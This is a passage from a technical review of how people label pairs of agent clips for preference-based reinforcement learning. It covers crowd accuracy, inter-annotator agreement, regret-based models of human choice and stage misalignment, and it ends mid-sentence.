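Bakshi and Bose also labelled clips themselves, but with better safeguards. They watched each pair side by side in random order, without knowing the returns, and could answer "can't tell". On 300 pairs of clips of a robot arm opening a drawer, one of them called 18% ties and got 97.6% of the rest right (about six mistakes). The other labelled a partly different set, called 13% ties and got 97.7% of the rest right. They agreed on all 73 pairs that both had labelled and neither had called a tie.

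The clips in those sets came from attempts with widely varying amounts of random noise, so many pairs were probably easy. In the 100 pairs of planned action sequences, by contrast, each sequence was the same plan with some random variation, and both researchers called about 70% of the pairs ties. Bakshi and Bose did not sort pairs by return gap, and here too the clips presumably looked alike as well as having similar returns. But their results suggest that careful people who may decline to answer leave most such pairs undecided and seldom mislabel them.

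Leaving out undecided pairs can make a reward model less useful. When Bakshi and Bose trained one only on the pairs that one of them had decided, with every pair in the correct order, a robot that searched hard for high-scoring plans didn't open the drawer in any of its 10 runs. When they added the 55 undecided pairs, also in the correct order, it succeeded in 6 of 10. It also succeeded in 6 of 10 when they left out 55 random pairs instead, so the smaller number of labels doesn't explain the failure. Ten runs per condition is modest evidence, but it suggests that a model can have gaps in what it has learned despite high accuracy on the answered pairs.

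### Labels from outsiders

Crowd workers can be much less accurate. Bakshi and Bose also used labels from Uni-RLHF, a public collection of crowd-sourced feedback. These labels agreed with the true order on 73% of pairs for a simulated cheetah and 64% for a one-legged hopper, with 10% to 15% ties. If ties were counted as disagreements, agreement on the decided pairs was higher, at about 81% to 86% for the cheetah and 71% to 75% for the hopper. The clips were four times as long as those in the drawer task and showed different robots, so inexperience is only one possible reason for the lower accuracy. These averages also don't show whether the errors fell on close pairs.

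*PAWS* (2026) tested its training method with labels from ten people who were not among its authors. Each person compared 50 pairs for each of two Meta-World tasks, button pressing and door opening, and each training run used one person's labels. On the door task, agents trained with one version of the method succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 74% for agents that simply imitated the recorded behaviour. Another method, trained on the same people's labels, reached 55%. Because success depends so much on the training method, it is a poor measure of how accurate the labels were, and an even poorer measure of their accuracy on close pairs.

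In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated trajectories one at a time instead of comparing them. They often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns, which a simulated teacher would have rated similarly. The participants may have been inconsistent, or they may have seen differences in behaviour that the return did not capture. Although these were ratings rather than comparisons, they give reason to doubt that outside labellers would treat every close pair as a tie.

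Nobody appears to have repeated the return-gap measurement with outside labellers. Christiano and colleagues' contractors spent three to five seconds on each pair. At that speed, 1,000 labels at each of five gaps would take four to seven hours of work in total, and the standard error at each gap would be at most 1.6 percentage points.

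## A crowd labels a simulated walker throughout its training

Metcalf and colleagues, who work at Apple, used outside labellers on a much larger scale. They collected about 280,000 judgements from 2,033 paid participants, who compared clips of a simulated two-legged walker learning to stand, walk or run, from its first aimless movements to a practised gait. The study doesn't sort pairs by return gap, so it doesn't directly measure how accurate people are on close pairs. It does show how useful the labels were for training and how often they agreed with the ground-truth reward at different stages.

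### Fifty votes on each pair

For all three tasks, the walker first moved at random for 1,000 steps and then explored for 9,000 steps without task reward. A program then used disagreement sampling to pick 200 pairs of clips for the crowd to judge. It sent out a new batch every 20,000 steps, ten in all, with the last at step 190,000. The walker then trained for another 310,000 steps without new labels.

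Fifty people judged each pair. They read a description of the task, watched the two clips side by side and said whether the first was better, the second was better, both were equally good, or they could not tell. The instructions for walking were written by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, and Metcalf and colleagues wrote similar ones for standing and running. The participants came from 46 countries and could stop whenever they liked. They judged 138 pairs each on average, but one person judged 1,897.

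The majority answer became the label. Pairs for which the majority could not tell were useless for training, and there were at most 27 of these among the 200 pairs in any round. The researchers did ten training runs per task, each using 100 randomly chosen pairs from the remainder in every round. All ten apparently drew on the same pool of crowd labels, so they show how much results vary with training and the choice of pairs, but not how much they would vary with a different crowd.

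For comparison, other walkers learned from a simulated teacher that always preferred the clip with the higher return and called a tie only if the returns were exactly equal. In both groups, the reward model learned how the walker's movements follow one another before it learned from the labels. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues report in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2023) that, with this first step, training needs about a tenth as many labels. A reward model trained without it might have done worse with so few labels from either source.

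A majority vote gives the same label whether people split 26 to 24 or 45 to 5, although under the Bradley–Terry model the first split implies a return gap of 0.08 and the second a gap of 2.2. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) instead uses methods from crowdsourcing research to combine people's labels, and these methods can also identify minority groups with different preferences.

### Better than perfect labels at first

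The first round allows the fairest comparison between the crowd and the simulated teacher, because none of the walkers had yet received feedback on its task. The crowd judged the same 200 pairs for all three tasks, and the simulated teacher labelled the 173 that the crowd had not rejected. Metcalf and colleagues then trained reward models on each set of labels, and used those models to train walkers for 20,000 steps.

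The measure of success was the normalised return. It compares the ground-truth reward a walker collects with what a walker trained directly on that reward collects at the same stage of training. A value of 1 means the two do equally well.

| Task | Crowd labels that match the ground truth | Normalised return, crowd labels | Normalised return, simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
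| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

The crowd disagreed with the ground truth on 25% to 42% of pairs, yet walkers trained on its labels scored higher on the ground-truth reward than those trained on perfect labels. The 1.01 for running is less impressive than it looks, because the comparison walker had presumably hardly begun to run that early in training either.

Ties probably explain some of the mismatches. The simulated teacher never called a tie, so every tie from the crowd counted as a mismatch. The paper shows ties in a chart but doesn't give the percentage. If the crowd called ties on 20% of the running pairs, it chose the better clip on 72.5% of the others, and if it called ties on 30%, it did so on 83%. Labellers who guessed and sometimes called ties would match the teacher less than half the time, so 50% is not the right baseline for guessing.

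Metcalf and colleagues think the ties are also why the crowd's labels worked better. Suppose two clips show the walker writhing on the ground, and one has a return 0.01 higher than the other. The simulated teacher labels that clip as better, just as it would if the return were 30 higher, and fitting the reward model to this label pushes the two predicted returns apart. A tie pulls them together, which better reflects the nearly equal returns. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) raises a similar concern that simulated teachers' labels, which depend only on which return is higher, may not match what people want when two clips perform about equally well.

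This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. The researchers could have let the simulated teacher call ties on close pairs, then checked whether its walkers did as well as those trained on human labels. If ties are the reason, people who honestly call close pairs equal improve the training data but lower their own match rate.

Metcalf and colleagues also scored how one-sided each vote was, from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous choice. For most first-round pairs the score was below 0.4, which they describe as a weak preference. If a share p of the voters chooses one clip and the rest choose the other, the score is

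[√(2p² + 2(1 − p)²) − 1] / (√2 − 1)

The paper's formula multiplies by √2 − 1 where it should divide, which would give a unanimous vote a score of only 0.17. The corrected formula gives an 80–20 split a score of 0.4, so a "weak" preference can be anything from an even split to a majority of nearly four to one.

### The gap after the last round

Walkers trained on the two kinds of label did about equally well until the last batch of labels, at step 190,000. After that, the crowd-trained walkers fell behind on all three tasks.

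| Task | Crowd labels, up to step 190,000 | Simulated labels, up to step 190,000 | Crowd labels, afterwards | Simulated labels, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The numbers are average normalised returns. Metcalf and colleagues give a spread of 0.03 to 0.05 for the later averages, so the difference of 0.07 for running is the least certain. None of the crowd-trained walkers has a lower average after step 190,000 than before, although Metcalf and colleagues describe the result as a drop in performance. These walkers improved less than the others, and hardly at all at standing.

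The researchers' explanation is that people guide the walker less well once its behaviour gets close to the target. Early in training, people can easily see which clip looks more like walking, but later they have to choose between two decent walks. The reward models trained on the crowd's labels then generalise poorly to good behaviour that was not in their training data.

The crowd-trained "walk" was a run, with both feet off the ground at one point. It still earned a normalised return of 0.80, so the ground-truth reward must be fairly high for running even when the task is to walk. Higher returns don't always mean that the walker did what people asked.

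Other experiments have not found such a gap. In *MENTOR* (2024), human labels differed from simulated ones on 10% to 20% of pairs, but agents trained on either kind learned at comparable rates. The researchers concluded that simulated labels could stand in for human ones. The agents had to push an object with a robot arm or find a way through four rooms, and progress on these tasks is probably easier to see than in a walker's gait.

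### Measuring agreement with Fleiss's kappa

People in this study disagreed less on later pairs, although one would expect them to disagree more if those pairs were harder to judge. Metcalf and colleagues used Fleiss's kappa to measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how far different people give the same label to the same pair. Kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, across all three tasks.

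Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), give an example in which two people sort utterances into statements and requests for information, and 95% are statements. If both people answer at random in those proportions, they agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

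To calculate Fleiss's kappa for the walker, take one pair of clips and find the share of all possible pairs of voters who gave the same answer. The average of this share over all pairs of clips is the observed agreement, P. Then find how often people gave each of the four answers overall, square these proportions and add them up. The result is the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ. Kappa is

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

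It is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts.

Suppose voters always choose one of the two clips, and the first and second clips win equally often. Chance agreement is then 0.5. If every pair splits the voters in the same proportions, p to 1 − p, kappa equals (2p − 1)². A kappa of 0.1 corresponds to a split of about 33 to 17 among 50 voters, and a kappa of 0.45 to about 42 to 8. Voters could also give two other answers, which complicates the real numbers, but the change is clearly large.

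For comparison, *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.49 for three people who compared 400 pairs of images and could call ties. When neither of two people called a tie, they chose the same image 84% of the time. So kappa can be just below 0.5 even when people agree fairly strongly on the pairs they don't tie.

In the first round, labellers agreed much more on some pairs than on others. About 30 of the 200 pairs had a kappa of around 0.5 when taken alone, but the overall kappa was only about 0.1, so votes on most of the other pairs must have been nearly even or scattered over the four answers.

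In other fields, too, people agree less when the options are similar. Annotators for *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), who ranked computer-generated images, agreed less when the images came from models of similar quality than when the models differed widely. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) attributes much of the disagreement among its labellers to pairs of similar texts, which were common because both texts came from the same policy.

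Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge that the rise in agreement suggests the choice became easier, possibly because more pairs contained one clearly better clip. Clips come from a store of the walker's past behaviour, so a pair labelled late in training could include a steady stride and a fall from early in training. An easier choice is hard to reconcile with Metcalf and colleagues' conclusion that labelling becomes more challenging for people.

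The evidence is more mixed for walking and running, where ties were about as common as preferences in the last round, so many pairs may still have been close. For standing, people moved steadily towards preferring one clip, and by the eighth round they agreed strongly on most pairs.

### Agreement without accuracy

A higher kappa doesn't guarantee more accurate labels. If people choose the better clip 66% of the time on every pair, kappa is only 0.1, but the majority of 50 voters is almost always right. If they instead choose the better clip 90% of the time on half of the pairs and the worse clip 75% of the time on the other half, kappa rises to about 0.45, but the majority is right on only half of the pairs.

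Artstein and Poesio treat agreement as necessary for valid labels but not sufficient. If people contradict each other, some must be wrong or the categories must be unsuitable. But poor agreement doesn't mean that each person is far from the truth. In *PADMÉ* (2026), three people compared outputs from language-model agents, and their agreement on the filtered pairs was 0.38 on a scale similar to kappa. When the researchers replaced one person at a time with the labels built into the data, average agreement rose to 0.50. People agreed with those labels more than with each other, as they would if each made independent mistakes.

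In *Application of video surveillance in preclinical safety studies in canines*, Eberhardt, Tekle and colleagues (2025) had 23 staff members watch 70 videos of dogs and look for signs of illness. They measured agreement among the observers with Fleiss's kappa, and accuracy by comparing the observers' answers with those of three experts. Both were substantial overall. The observers missed very few signs of illness but recognised normal behaviour only 56% of the time, so their mistakes seem to have leaned towards seeing illness in healthy dogs.

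Shared errors affect machine learning differently from random ones. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), trained neural networks on simulated labels with deliberate mistakes. When the mistakes were random, the networks could largely tolerate them, even at very low kappas. When the simulated labellers overused one of the five labels, the networks learned to overuse it too. The networks then looked more accurate than they were, because the researchers tested them against labels with the same fault. This sometimes happened even with a kappa above 0.8, which researchers in that field widely treated as a guarantee of good data.

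### Other explanations for the late gap

If late behaviour is harder to judge, the crowd's match rate should fall in the last rounds. For walking it did fall in the last two, but for standing and running it rose slightly. Standing fits the explanation worst, because it has by far the largest gap in performance, 0.61 against 0.96.

Standing also had the lowest match rate overall, after a sharp drop in the second round, even though people increasingly agreed with one another. They seem to have shared an idea of standing that differs from the reward formula, which would explain this pattern better than an inability to tell the clips apart. People may, for example, care whether the walker keeps still. Random errors probably didn't cause many of the mismatches, since the majority of 50 votes is reliable unless the gap is very small. Ties would explain some of them, but ties became rarer on this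 task.

The explanation also treats two clips that are close to the target as if they were close to each other. To find out whether close pairs caused the trouble, Metcalf and colleagues would have to break down the match rate by return gap. They shouldn't need more labels, because they have about 50 votes on each of more than 5,000 pairs, along with the ground-truth returns. Even the closest tenth would contain over 500 pairs, whereas Mu and colleagues had only 60 labels at each gap.

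The comparison between crowd and simulated labels is also less direct after the first round, because each group of walkers produced its own clips. If one group learned slightly faster, its next clips showed better behaviour, and labels on them may have given the reward model more information about good movement. Small early differences could therefore grow even if people judged late clips as accurately as early ones.

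Another possible explanation is that the late gap came from errors in all ten rounds that new labels had kept in check. While labelling continued, a walker that scored well without deserving to could appear in the next batch, and people could mark it down. The gap opened just as the labels stopped, and the walkers then had 310,000 steps to exploit any weakness in their reward models. More labelling after step 190,000 might have prevented the gap.

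The researchers could distinguish between these possibilities using the existing clips, by replacing the crowd's answers from the last few rounds with ground-truth labels and retraining the reward model and walker. If the walker then performed as well as it did with simulated labels, the late answers would explain the shortfall. If replacing the early answers had the same effect, difficulty late in training would be a poor explanation.

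The crowd may also have changed. People could join or leave at any time, and those who labelled hundreds of pairs may have changed their standards. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) calls this labeller drift. Its researchers included the same type of comparison in most batches to detect it, and found that people's preferences stayed roughly constant. Metcalf and colleagues used different clips in each round, so they can't tell whether a change in agreement came from the people or from the clips.

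### Training without the disputed pairs

If the pairs people disagree on are mostly noise, leaving them out should help. Metcalf and colleagues tested this with the first-round labels. For each task, they trained one reward model on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, one on the 100 with the lowest, and one on 100 random pairs. The normalised returns were:

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
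|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random pairs | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Random pairs worked better than high-agreement pairs for standing and, by a wide margin, for walking. High-agreement pairs worked better for running, but the difference was within one standard deviation. The pairs with the lowest agreement were worst on every task. Only 173 pairs were usable, so 27 were in both the highest-agreement hundred and the lowest-agreement hundred, and the real contrast between the two groups must be larger than measured.

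One possible reason is that a reward model trained only on clear-cut pairs learns what makes a clip obviously better, but little about behaviours that are roughly equal. The agreement score may add to the problem, because an even split and a tie both score 0. Choosing the highest scores therefore removes ties, which makes the labels more like those of the simulated teacher. These labels gave nearly the same result as the simulated ones for standing (0.55 against 0.54) but did considerably worse for walking, so a lack of ties can't be the whole explanation.

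The result fits what Bakshi and Bose found with robot plans, where leaving out the undecided pairs made the reward model much less useful. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), *Learning to summarize from human feedback* similarly found that excluding low-confidence labels for text summaries generally did not improve its reward model.

Metcalf and colleagues ran this test only on clips from the first round, when the walker was mostly moving aimlessly. People may disagree about these clips because neither clip in a pair resembles the task. Late in training, they may disagree because both clips resemble it, so leaving out disputed pairs could have a different effect. The crowd's labels from the last rounds would be enough to test this.

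## People who prefer the clip with the lower return

In a study by Metcalf and colleagues, the crowd judging simulated walkers increasingly agreed about which one stood better, but their choices often differed from the reward formula's ranking. This can happen when people see both clips clearly but care about something other than the return. In that case, some labels counted as errors are sound judgements, and the match rate understates how well people can tell clips apart.

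Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. In the second, the car is about to crash at the start but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher return because the crash hasn't happened yet, while the scrape lowers the return of the second. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers will prefer the second clip.

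### Regret

They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour from the same starting point. When every action has a predictable result, the formula is

regret = V(start) − [R + V(end)]

where R is the clip's return and V is the value of a state, meaning the total reward that the best possible policy would collect from there until the task ends. The bracket adds what the agent collected during the clip to the most it could still collect afterwards. Regret is zero if every action was optimal, and positive otherwise. The probability of choosing a clip then follows the Bradley–Terry curve, with the amount by which the other clip's regret is higher in place of the return gap.

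Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the agent starts 5 steps from its goal, so V(start) is −5. One clip shows three steps straight towards the goal. Its return is −3 and it ends 2 steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−3 − 2) = 0. Another clip shows one step forwards and two steps back. Its return is also −3, but it ends 6 steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−3 − 6) = 4. Each backward step adds 2 to the regret, one for the step itself and one for undoing it. People should split evenly between these clips if they judge by return, but 98% should choose the direct one if they judge by regret. The second result seems much more likely.

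Now suppose the direct clip crosses a rough patch that lowers its return by 1, to −4. The agent could have avoided the patch without a detour, so the clip's regret rises to 1. The dithering clip's return is now higher by 1, so 73% of people who judge by return should choose it. But the direct clip's regret is lower by 3, so 95% of people who judge by regret should choose the direct clip. The match rate for people who judge by regret would be 5% on this pair, far worse than guessing, even though they perceived both clips correctly.

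The regret gap is the return gap plus the difference in how much each agent's position improved. When the return gap is tiny, that difference therefore determines nearly every choice, and the match rate may fall towards 50%, as it would for labellers who work down a ranked list of criteria.

### A delivery van on a grid

Knox and colleagues built a game to find out which quantity people follow. In it, a delivery van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination gives a reward of 50, hitting a sheep gives −50, and either one ends the episode. Every other move gives −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. A roadblock subtracts 1 more, and a coin adds 1, which at best cancels the penalty for the move. The researchers wanted bad driving to be easy to recognise but the best route to be hard to work out from most cells, as in many real tasks.

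The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They first learned the rules by driving the van themselves. The instructions gave all rewards in dollars and described the goal as the best financial outcome for the van, so participants knew the reward function, unlike most labellers. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips and could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell".

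Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people and kept data from 50. They dropped 58 who did badly on a quiz about the rules, and another 35 who at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. The sheep pairs worked like catch trials, because hitting a sheep is far worse by both return and regret.

The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 answers about 1,245 different pairs, not counting "can't tell" answers. At 40 to 50 pairs each, they would have seen 2,000 to 2,500 pairs in total, so they may have been unable to decide on a tenth to a quarter of them. As with the skipped pairs in *CLARIFY*, the data probably lack many of the hardest comparisons.

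The researchers collected the answers in two stages. In the first, they listed every possible three-move clip, which gave nearly 30 million pairs, and sampled pairs with a range of differences in return and position. They deliberately included many pairs that return and regret rank in opposite orders. This stage supplied 1,437 answers. When the researchers fitted a reward function to these answers assuming that people judge by return, the resulting policy always did worse than moving at random. When they assumed that people judge by regret, the policy was always nearly optimal.

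Label quality probably has little to do with the failure. In every first-stage pair, both vans made the same number of moves before the clip or the episode ended. Since choices reveal only differences between returns, these labels can't show whether a move costs 1 or earns 1. If moves earned money, the best policy would be never to arrive. Regret avoids this problem because the choices it predicts would change with the best policy.

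The second stage was meant only to help the return-based method. It added pairs in which the two episodes ended at different times, or only one ended. The paper attributes 311 answers to this stage, which leaves 64 of the 1,812 unaccounted for. Both methods produced nearly optimal policies from large sets of labels drawn from the combined data. The regret-based method did so more often from small sets of about 18 to 90 labels.

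### How well return and regret predicted choices

Knox and colleagues also used the true rewards to predict people's answers, and measured the cross-entropy loss on held-out answers. The last column below converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the actual answer.

| Assumption about how people choose | Loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
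|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.693 | 50% |
| By return | 0.620 | 54% |
| By regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| By a fitted mixture of return, start value and end value | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicted the answers better than return did, but neither predicted them well. Ties are part of the reason, because even a perfect prediction of a tie has a loss of 0.693.

In the fitted mixture, where return has a weight of 1, people gave a weight of 0.94 to the value of the van's final position and −0.53 to the value of its starting position. Under pure regret these weights would be 1 and −1, and under pure return both would be 0. So people cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about what it earned on the way, but made only about half the allowance for its starting position that regret makes. Suppose two vans each make three perfect moves on ordinary road, one starting 5 moves from the destination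 and the other 15. They are tied on return and on regret, but the fitted weights predict that about 80% of people will choose the van nearer the destination.

In the most informative analysis of close pairs, Knox and colleagues held the return gap fixed. They looked separately at pairs whose returns differed by exactly 1 and by exactly 2, which are small gaps beside the reward of 50 for a delivery. In both groups, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. If people had simply failed to see which van spent less, their mistakes would not be related to where the vans were heading.

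Knox and colleagues also tried adding a fixed chance of a random answer to each model, as Christiano and colleagues had done with a 10% chance. To their surprise, this improved none of the predictions. They had already removed the people who got a sheep pair wrong, which may have left few careless answers in the data.

Regret may describe people's preferences less well on other tasks. A participant in the delivery game can count the moves to the destination, but few people could say how far the best possible gait would carry a walker from a given pose. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is less realistic when those people lack expertise.

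The two standards give the same answer when both clips start in the same state, every action has a predictable result, and both clips run to the end of the task. The start values then cancel, and no reward remains to be collected at the end. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) assumes comparisons of whole trajectories instead of short clips, to reduce the problems that a wrong model of human preferences can cause. However, whole trajectories take longer to watch, and the paper's experiments used simulated labels.

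### Good decisions with bad results

When the result of an action depends on chance, Knox and colleagues calculate regret from the action's average result, not from what happened in the clip. In one of their examples, an agent can choose a safe action worth 0 or take a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better decision. Someone who judges clips by the agent's decisions should therefore prefer a clip in which the agent gambles and loses 10 over one in which it takes the safe action and gets 0.

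If the prize is 9 instead of 11, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average, and the agent should play safe. A labeller who always chooses the higher return will rank winning above playing safe, and playing safe above losing, whichever prize is on offer, so those labels can't show whether the agent should gamble. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited error-free labels always identify the best policies if they are based on regret, but not always if they are based on return. A match rate of 100% is therefore not always ideal for training.

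Whether people judge this way is less certain, because Knox and colleagues ran their human study only on a task without chance. They suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training and screen design influence which they choose.

### Returns displayed above the clips

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, also found people choosing the clip with the lower return. Their method starts from a rough reward written in advance and learns a correction to it from people's choices. Five volunteers compared clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window, with a budget of 400 comparisons spread over the first 200,000 steps of training. The screen displayed each clip's return above it. The researchers asked the volunteers to avoid ties and offered the returns as a guide for hard pairs.

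In some comparisons, including one the paper illustrates, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower return. Cao and colleagues explain that behaviour with a high return can look clumsy or indirect to a person. They don't say how many comparisons had this result.

These labels cannot show how well people perceive small differences, because the volunteers could see each clip's return. A volunteer who saw no difference between two clips could pick the one with the higher return, so the match rate on close pairs might be high anyway.

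Displaying the returns makes a choice of the lower-return clip more convincing as evidence of a real preference. These volunteers could read which clip had the higher return, so they are unlikely to have misjudged it unless they had stopped looking at the numbers. Seeing the numbers may also have led volunteers to choose some higher-return clips they would otherwise have rejected, in which case choices against the return would have been more common without the display.

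Regret would explain some of these choices but perhaps not all. The reward for the window task depends on how close the robot's hand is to the handle and how far the window is open, and has no term for smooth movement. An indirect movement wastes time, so it may well have a higher regret. But if an awkward movement opens the window as quickly as a graceful one, its regret is no higher, and someone who rejects it cares about a quality missing from the reward.

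### What labellers think the agent can do

Two people who judge by regret can still disagree if they have different expectations of the agent. Regret compares a clip with the best possible behaviour, which the agent may never achieve. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* proposes that labellers instead judge actions by how they expect the agent to behave.

Suppose two clips have the same start and the same return. One ends at the edge of a cliff, 2 steps from the goal, and the other ends on open ground, 4 steps away. If each step has a reward of −1, a perfect agent would get 2 more from the cliff edge than from open ground. But a labeller may think the agent has a 10% chance of falling, with a reward of −50. By that estimate, the cliff edge is worth 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−50) = −6.8 and open ground is worth −4, so the clip that ends on open ground is better by 2.8.

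The paper's human study tested the effect of such beliefs with videos from a driving simulator. Some participants first watched a car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely. Others watched a car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, the car drove legally along the same route, but faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed responses from 46 in each group, after attention checks and random removals to make the groups equal in size.

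People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the crash would be more cautious about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. All the groups compared clips from the same pool, so differences in what they could see are unlikely to explain the effect. But the researchers analysed only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, so beliefs may affect judgements differently when people hesitate over a pair.

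Whether a cautious label is a mistake depends on how well the agent will eventually perform. The researchers also simulated agents that cross a grid with cliffs and sometimes move at random, along with labellers who assumed various rates of random movement. Agents usually earned higher returns when the labellers assumed the true rate, but not always. When agents moved at random half the time, the average return was −7.36 with labellers who assumed the true rate and −8.45 with labellers who assumed perfect control. When agents moved at random a tenth of the time, the average return was 1.47 with labellers who assumed the true rate and 3.11 with labellers who assumed perfect control.

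### Close pairs under regret

Replacing return with regret changes which pairs of clips are close, but some pairs still are. The two clips that both return −3 become easy to judge, while the gamble becomes harder. The clip in which the agent loses 10 and the clip in which it plays safe have very different returns, but their regrets differ by only 0.5, so on the logistic curve just 62% of people would choose the better decision.

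If people judge by regret, close pairs should also become more common as the agent improves. Regret can't be less than zero, so once every clip has a regret below 0.5, no two clips can differ by more than 0.5, and people will choose correctly at most 62% of the time. Returns can still differ widely, even between two perfect clips, if the clips start in different states. The shrinking differences in regret lend some support to Metcalf and colleagues' view that labelling gets harder late in training.

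Regret can also be harder to judge than return. A labeller who knows the prices can add up what a van's three moves cost. To judge regret, the labeller must also estimate how well the van could have done from its starting position and how well it could still do from its final one. People's estimates will vary, which adds another source of error when comparing similar clips.

The skipped pairs in *CLARIFY* also can't easily be explained by labellers using a different standard, so at least some of the difficulty in judging close pairs is probably real.

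### Telling misperception from a different standard

Knox and colleagues have published the delivery data, which could help to separate the two explanations. Other researchers could sort the 1,812 answers by return gap and by regret gap. If accuracy depended strongly on the regret gap, but hardly at all on the return gap among pairs with similar regret gaps, people would be judging by regret rather than return, and the close pairs would be those whose clips had similar regret.

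A new experiment could focus on pairs where return and regret favour different clips. In the pair with the dithering and direct clips, the dithering clip is ahead by 1 on return and the direct clip is ahead by 3 on regret. People who judge by return but can't see the difference well should choose the dithering clip between 50% and 73% of the time, while people who judge by regret should choose it only 5% of the time. Twenty independent labels would be enough to tell these apart. If people guessed, there would be only a 2% chance of five or fewer labels favouring the dithering clip, but if they judged by regret, that result would be almost certain.

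A match rate well below 50% doesn't rule out misperception, because labellers may all fall for the same illusion, such as the fake grasps in OpenAI's 2017 experiment. Researchers should therefore also ask a factual question, such as which walker travelled further. Labellers who answer correctly but prefer the other walker are judging by something other than distance, while those who answer wrongly have misperceived the clips. Slower playback should reduce factual mistakes but not differences in standards.

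Researchers can also try to change the standard people judge by and check whether the labels change. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments that steered some people towards judging by regret and others towards judging by return. The change in the value of the agent's position affected choices independently of the return among people steered towards regret, and had significantly less influence among those steered towards return. People can therefore adopt a different standard to some extent, so not all their choices against the return come from failing to see the difference.

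A fuller version of this experiment would sort pairs by return gap and show the same pairs to two groups who know the reward function. One group would say which clip earned more, and the other would say which showed better behaviour. The first group's error rate would measure how well people perceive small differences in return. If the second group disagreed with the returns more often, the difference would measure how much people judge by something other than return. For walkers and robot arms, researchers could estimate each clip's regret by running a well-trained policy from its first and last frames and recording how much reward the policy collects.

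## Clips that look different but are hard to rank

Two clips of a robot arm opening a window can be easy to tell apart but hard to rank. In one, the gripper moves towards the handle. In the other, it is already holding the handle and sliding the window open. It isn't obvious how a labeller should decide whether a neat approach is better than a slightly jerky pull.

In *STAIR*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) call this problem stage misalignment and argue that comparing clips from different stages of a task produces ambiguous answers. They draw on event segmentation theory from cognitive science, which holds that people divide what they watch into separate events. Comparing clips across the boundary between two events would then take more mental effort. The team belongs to the same circle of researchers as those behind *S-EPOA* and *CLARIFY*.

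### Reaching against pulling

To test how people compare different stages of a task, Luan and colleagues randomly paired clips of about one second from a well-trained robot arm's runs. The researchers, who knew the tasks, labelled the pairs themselves. They gave 20 answers for each task, and could choose either clip or call the two indistinguishable. They clearly preferred clips that started later in the task. The paper plots their answers by starting time but doesn't report the share of "indistinguishable" answers.

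This result does not fit well with the claim that such pairs are hard to rank. If people usually pick the later clip, they have an easy way to rank the two, at least when the clips are far apart in time. Their choices also resemble those in Knox and colleagues' delivery game, where people favoured the van nearer its destination. These choices probably agree with the ground-truth reward too, since rewards in Meta-World tend to rise as the arm gets closer to finishing, so pairs like these could raise the match rate.

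The answers are less useful for training. A robot that hasn't yet reached the handle can only choose between ways of reaching for it. Learning that pulling is better than reaching doesn't help with that choice.

Luan and colleagues illustrate the loss with a simulated task that has 100 stages and five possible actions in each. The reward for an action is the value of its stage plus 0 to 10 points for the action itself. Suppose one stage is worth 60 points and another 20. Any action in the first stage then earns at least 60 and any action in the second at most 30, so every comparison between them favours the first stage, whichever actions the clips show. Reward models learned more from pairs within one stage than from random pairs, even though the simulated answers followed the true reward.

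With 100 stages, only about one random pair in a hundred falls within a single stage, so avoiding pairs that span two stages helps a lot. The researchers count two stages in opening a window. If these last equally long, half of all random pairs already fall within one stage, so avoiding the others helps much less.

### Measuring the distance between stages

To find pairs from the same stage without anyone marking where stages begin, Luan and colleagues measure how readily the robot gets from one state to another under its current policy. The distance from state x to state y is

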